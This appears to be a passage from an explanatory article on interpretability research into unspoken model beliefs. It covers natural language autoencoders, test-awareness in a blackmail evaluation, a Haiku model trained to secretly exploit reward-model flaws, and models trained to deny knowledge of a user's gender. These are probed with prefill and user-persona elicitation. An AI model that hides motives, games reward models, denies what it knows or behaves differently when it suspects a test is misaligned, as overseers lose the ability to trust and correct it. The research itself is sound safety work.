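FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 is perfect. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a good deal of each activation is missing from the explanation, and the missing part could include a belief about the user.

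This procedure doesn't require the explanations to make sense to a person. In early experiments, some verbalisers began writing garbled text while the FVE kept rising, much as the Alignment Research Center's counterexample would suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

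The summaries also influenced the style of the explanations. The researchers had asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read each passage, which may be partly why the explanations read like thoughts. Their style is therefore not evidence that they are accurate.

### Unspoken beliefs about the user

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to someone who had written only in English. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This idea appeared in the explanations before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

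The researchers examined five such conversations, each switching to a different language. In all five, the eventual language appeared in the explanations well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The team suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's "real" language from slight clues.

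This is good evidence that the NLA detected something real, since it led the researchers to a cause they could check. It is weaker evidence of exactly what the model believed, because the count of language names can't distinguish a belief that the user is Russian from a plan to reply in Russian.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) compared NLAs with asking the model directly. They used blog posts by people in three age groups, English essays by native speakers of nine other languages, and extracts from books of three historical periods, and removed any text that gave the answer away. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to identify the age group, native language or period, using 32 wordings of the question. The model received either the text itself or only NLA explanations of its own activations while reading that text. With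 almost every wording, it was more accurate when given the explanations.

A small model's activations therefore seem to carry information about a writer that is missing from the model's answers. Alternatively, the verbaliser, which has had extra training, may be adding its own guesses. The advantage may also be limited to small models, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with either kind of input.

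### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

Because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, developers want to detect suspicions that it doesn't write down. In one run of a blackmail test similar to the one given to Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

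To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and produced an explanation for each token. A second model graded the explanations and flagged a transcript if any of the 50 indicated that the first model had inferred that it was being tested. The grader flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the first model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports individual rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26 percent on a well-known coding benchmark, and under 1 percent on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

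One flagged explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts. The comparison with real use is therefore essential. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing tests.

Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so the researchers tried to change it. They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the share fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

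These results make it likely that NLAs detect a real suspicion of being tested, but the percentages don't measure how common or strong that suspicion is. In the blackmail test, the model voiced this suspicion in writing more often than the NLA method detected it, because the 50 random tokens usually didn't include the relevant part of a long response.

The researchers also showed that changing an explanation can change the model's behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the NLA explanation to say that the model would be penalised for even numbers, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers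 much more often than it did after steering in a random direction. The effect depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

### Searching for a hidden motive

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a secret motive. During post-training, a reward model often scores answers in place of human judges. The researchers trained Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 flaws all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then taught Haiku to exploit most of these flaws and hide this.

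Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an AI investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Noticing the chocolate was not enough to win; the investigator had to discover that the model knew about the flaws and was exploiting them. Anthropic reports that the investigator, without access to the training data, won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

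An investigator with an NLA still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts, and it didn't find significantly more of the odd behaviours than an investigator without one. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a later layer produced explanations that mentioned particular flaws but never connected them to reward models. When the investigator could search the text containing the invented study, it usually found the answer quickly, and the NLA did not help.

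### False statements in the explanations

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model has read. For example, one explanation of a couplet about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. A reader can catch such errors by checking the text, but can't check statements about what the model was thinking in the same way.

The training method allows these errors because a false statement can still help the reconstructor. If a passage is about Korean royal history, naming a king the passage doesn't mention still moves the reconstructed activation in roughly the right direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting statements one at a time. On average, deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false statements on a related subject harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones.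 The differences were too noisy to identify which individual statements were false.

They therefore advise reading explanations for their themes. General statements about a text's subject were more often right than specific details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations for nearby tokens.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a deeper objection. A good reconstruction shows that the text is enough to identify the activation, but not that the activation does what the text describes. To test that, a researcher has to change the activation and see how the model responds, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the odd numbers. They did this in only a few cases, so most statements about a model's motives haven't been tested this way.

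More training doesn't necessarily reduce false statements. Their share stayed roughly constant as the Claude NLAs trained. Lek, Xia and colleagues studied three open-weight model families in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) and found that false statements could increase during training. They limited the increase by training the verbaliser to describe the whole range of activations that an explanation could fit, instead of a single one.

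Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true statements directly, using Claude to judge whether they were true. Doing this throughout training reduced errors in the explanations but made them vague. Limiting the reward to a short final phase made the statements more accurate without worsening most other results.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to run, because the verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens about each token it explains. Explaining every token becomes impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens, so researchers have to choose which tokens to explain.

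### Models trained to keep a secret

These methods are all hard to judge when nobody knows what the model believes. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to have secrets that the researchers had chosen.

Researchers trained some models to use the user's gender while denying that they knew it. One version of the training data contained 500 questions from a user, on subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a woman. A second version had answers that suited a man. The data never stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it. Further examples taught the model to deny this knowledge when asked. A second type of model gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and a third followed coded instructions that it refused to reveal.

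A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret with the help of various methods. Some of these needed only the ability to write part of the conversation:

- **Starting the answer.** The researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue.
- **Writing as the user.** They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, since the training for secrecy had applied mainly to the assistant's replies.
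- **Showing examples.** They filled the prompt with conversations in which an assistant gave away its secrets.

Other methods used the model's activations. The logit lens converts the activations of a middle layer directly into the words they make most likely. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a small number of features that people can often interpret. The researchers also added random noise to the activations, hoping this would make the model reveal what it had inferred.

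Starting the model's answer for it and having it write as the user worked best. Both succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with the coded instructions and with the gender models, where a random guess would be right half the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. Noise and example conversations did little. Almost nothing revealed the secret word, because training had so strongly suppressed that particular word. Asking for it in another language improved success.

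Cywiński and colleagues suggest that reading the activations was less effective because a model can refuse to discuss the user's gender without first retrieving it. The information may therefore not be in the activations at that moment, and a developer who looks for a secret only while the model is denying it may miss it.

Newer methods have improved on these results. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. These oracles identified the coded instructions 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method that used activations. They identified the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent. But an oracle answers even when it has little evidence, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it often guesses wrongly. The question can also suggest an answer, so an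 oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian might say yes because that sounds plausible. An NLA receives no such hint.

A simpler approach that requires no training may do as well. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) built a database of 26 million activations together with the text around each one. An AI agent looks up the stored activations most similar to the one it is investigating, guesses what they have in common and tests the guess. This approach beat both oracles and sparse autoencoders at finding secrets. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that the trained methods do not yet extract much beyond what is already in their training data.

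*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports another comparison, in which a method that also needs no training did better on average than oracles and NLAs at identifying how fine-tuning had changed misaligned models. Oracles scored slightly higher than NLAs overall.

All these artificial secrets are simpler than what a model learns about people in ordinary training. The guesser in the gender experiment also knew that the secret concerned the user's gender. Starting the model's answer with "The user's gender is" works only for someone who already suspects that gender matters. To find a pattern that nobody has thought of, such as the one about sellers who apologise twice, developers need a method that doesn't depend on asking the right question. NLAs offer this, but they produce more false statements to sort through.

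### Models that teach people what they know

Another approach is to have the model teach people about itself, which Been Kim and colleagues call agentic interpretability in a 2025 paper. In conversation, the model would use its knowledge of people to work out what a person already understands and explain what they are missing. Kim and colleagues accept that this depends on the model cooperating, so it is a poor way to investigate a model that may be deceiving its developers.

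The best-known test used chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, so it could discover ideas that are absent from human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for such ideas and kept those that another program could learn from examples. They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated the ideas, along with the moves AlphaZero chose. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. With so few players, practice may account for some of the improvement.

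Christiano and colleagues considered a version of this remedy for the vault, in which AI assistants teach people enough to recognise even sophisticated tampering and label it correctly. Their counterexample is that training an AI to explain things may take far more computation than training it only to predict them. An AI might learn to predict a protein's shape, for example, long before it could explain why the protein folds that way. A company that could afford only enough training for prediction would still have knowledge in its model that nobody understood.

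Knowledge about people may be easier to teach than knowledge about proteins, because much of it concerns things people already have words for. Developers would still need to be tested, as the grandmasters were, to see whether learning a pattern from the model helped them predict the behaviour of new people better than before.
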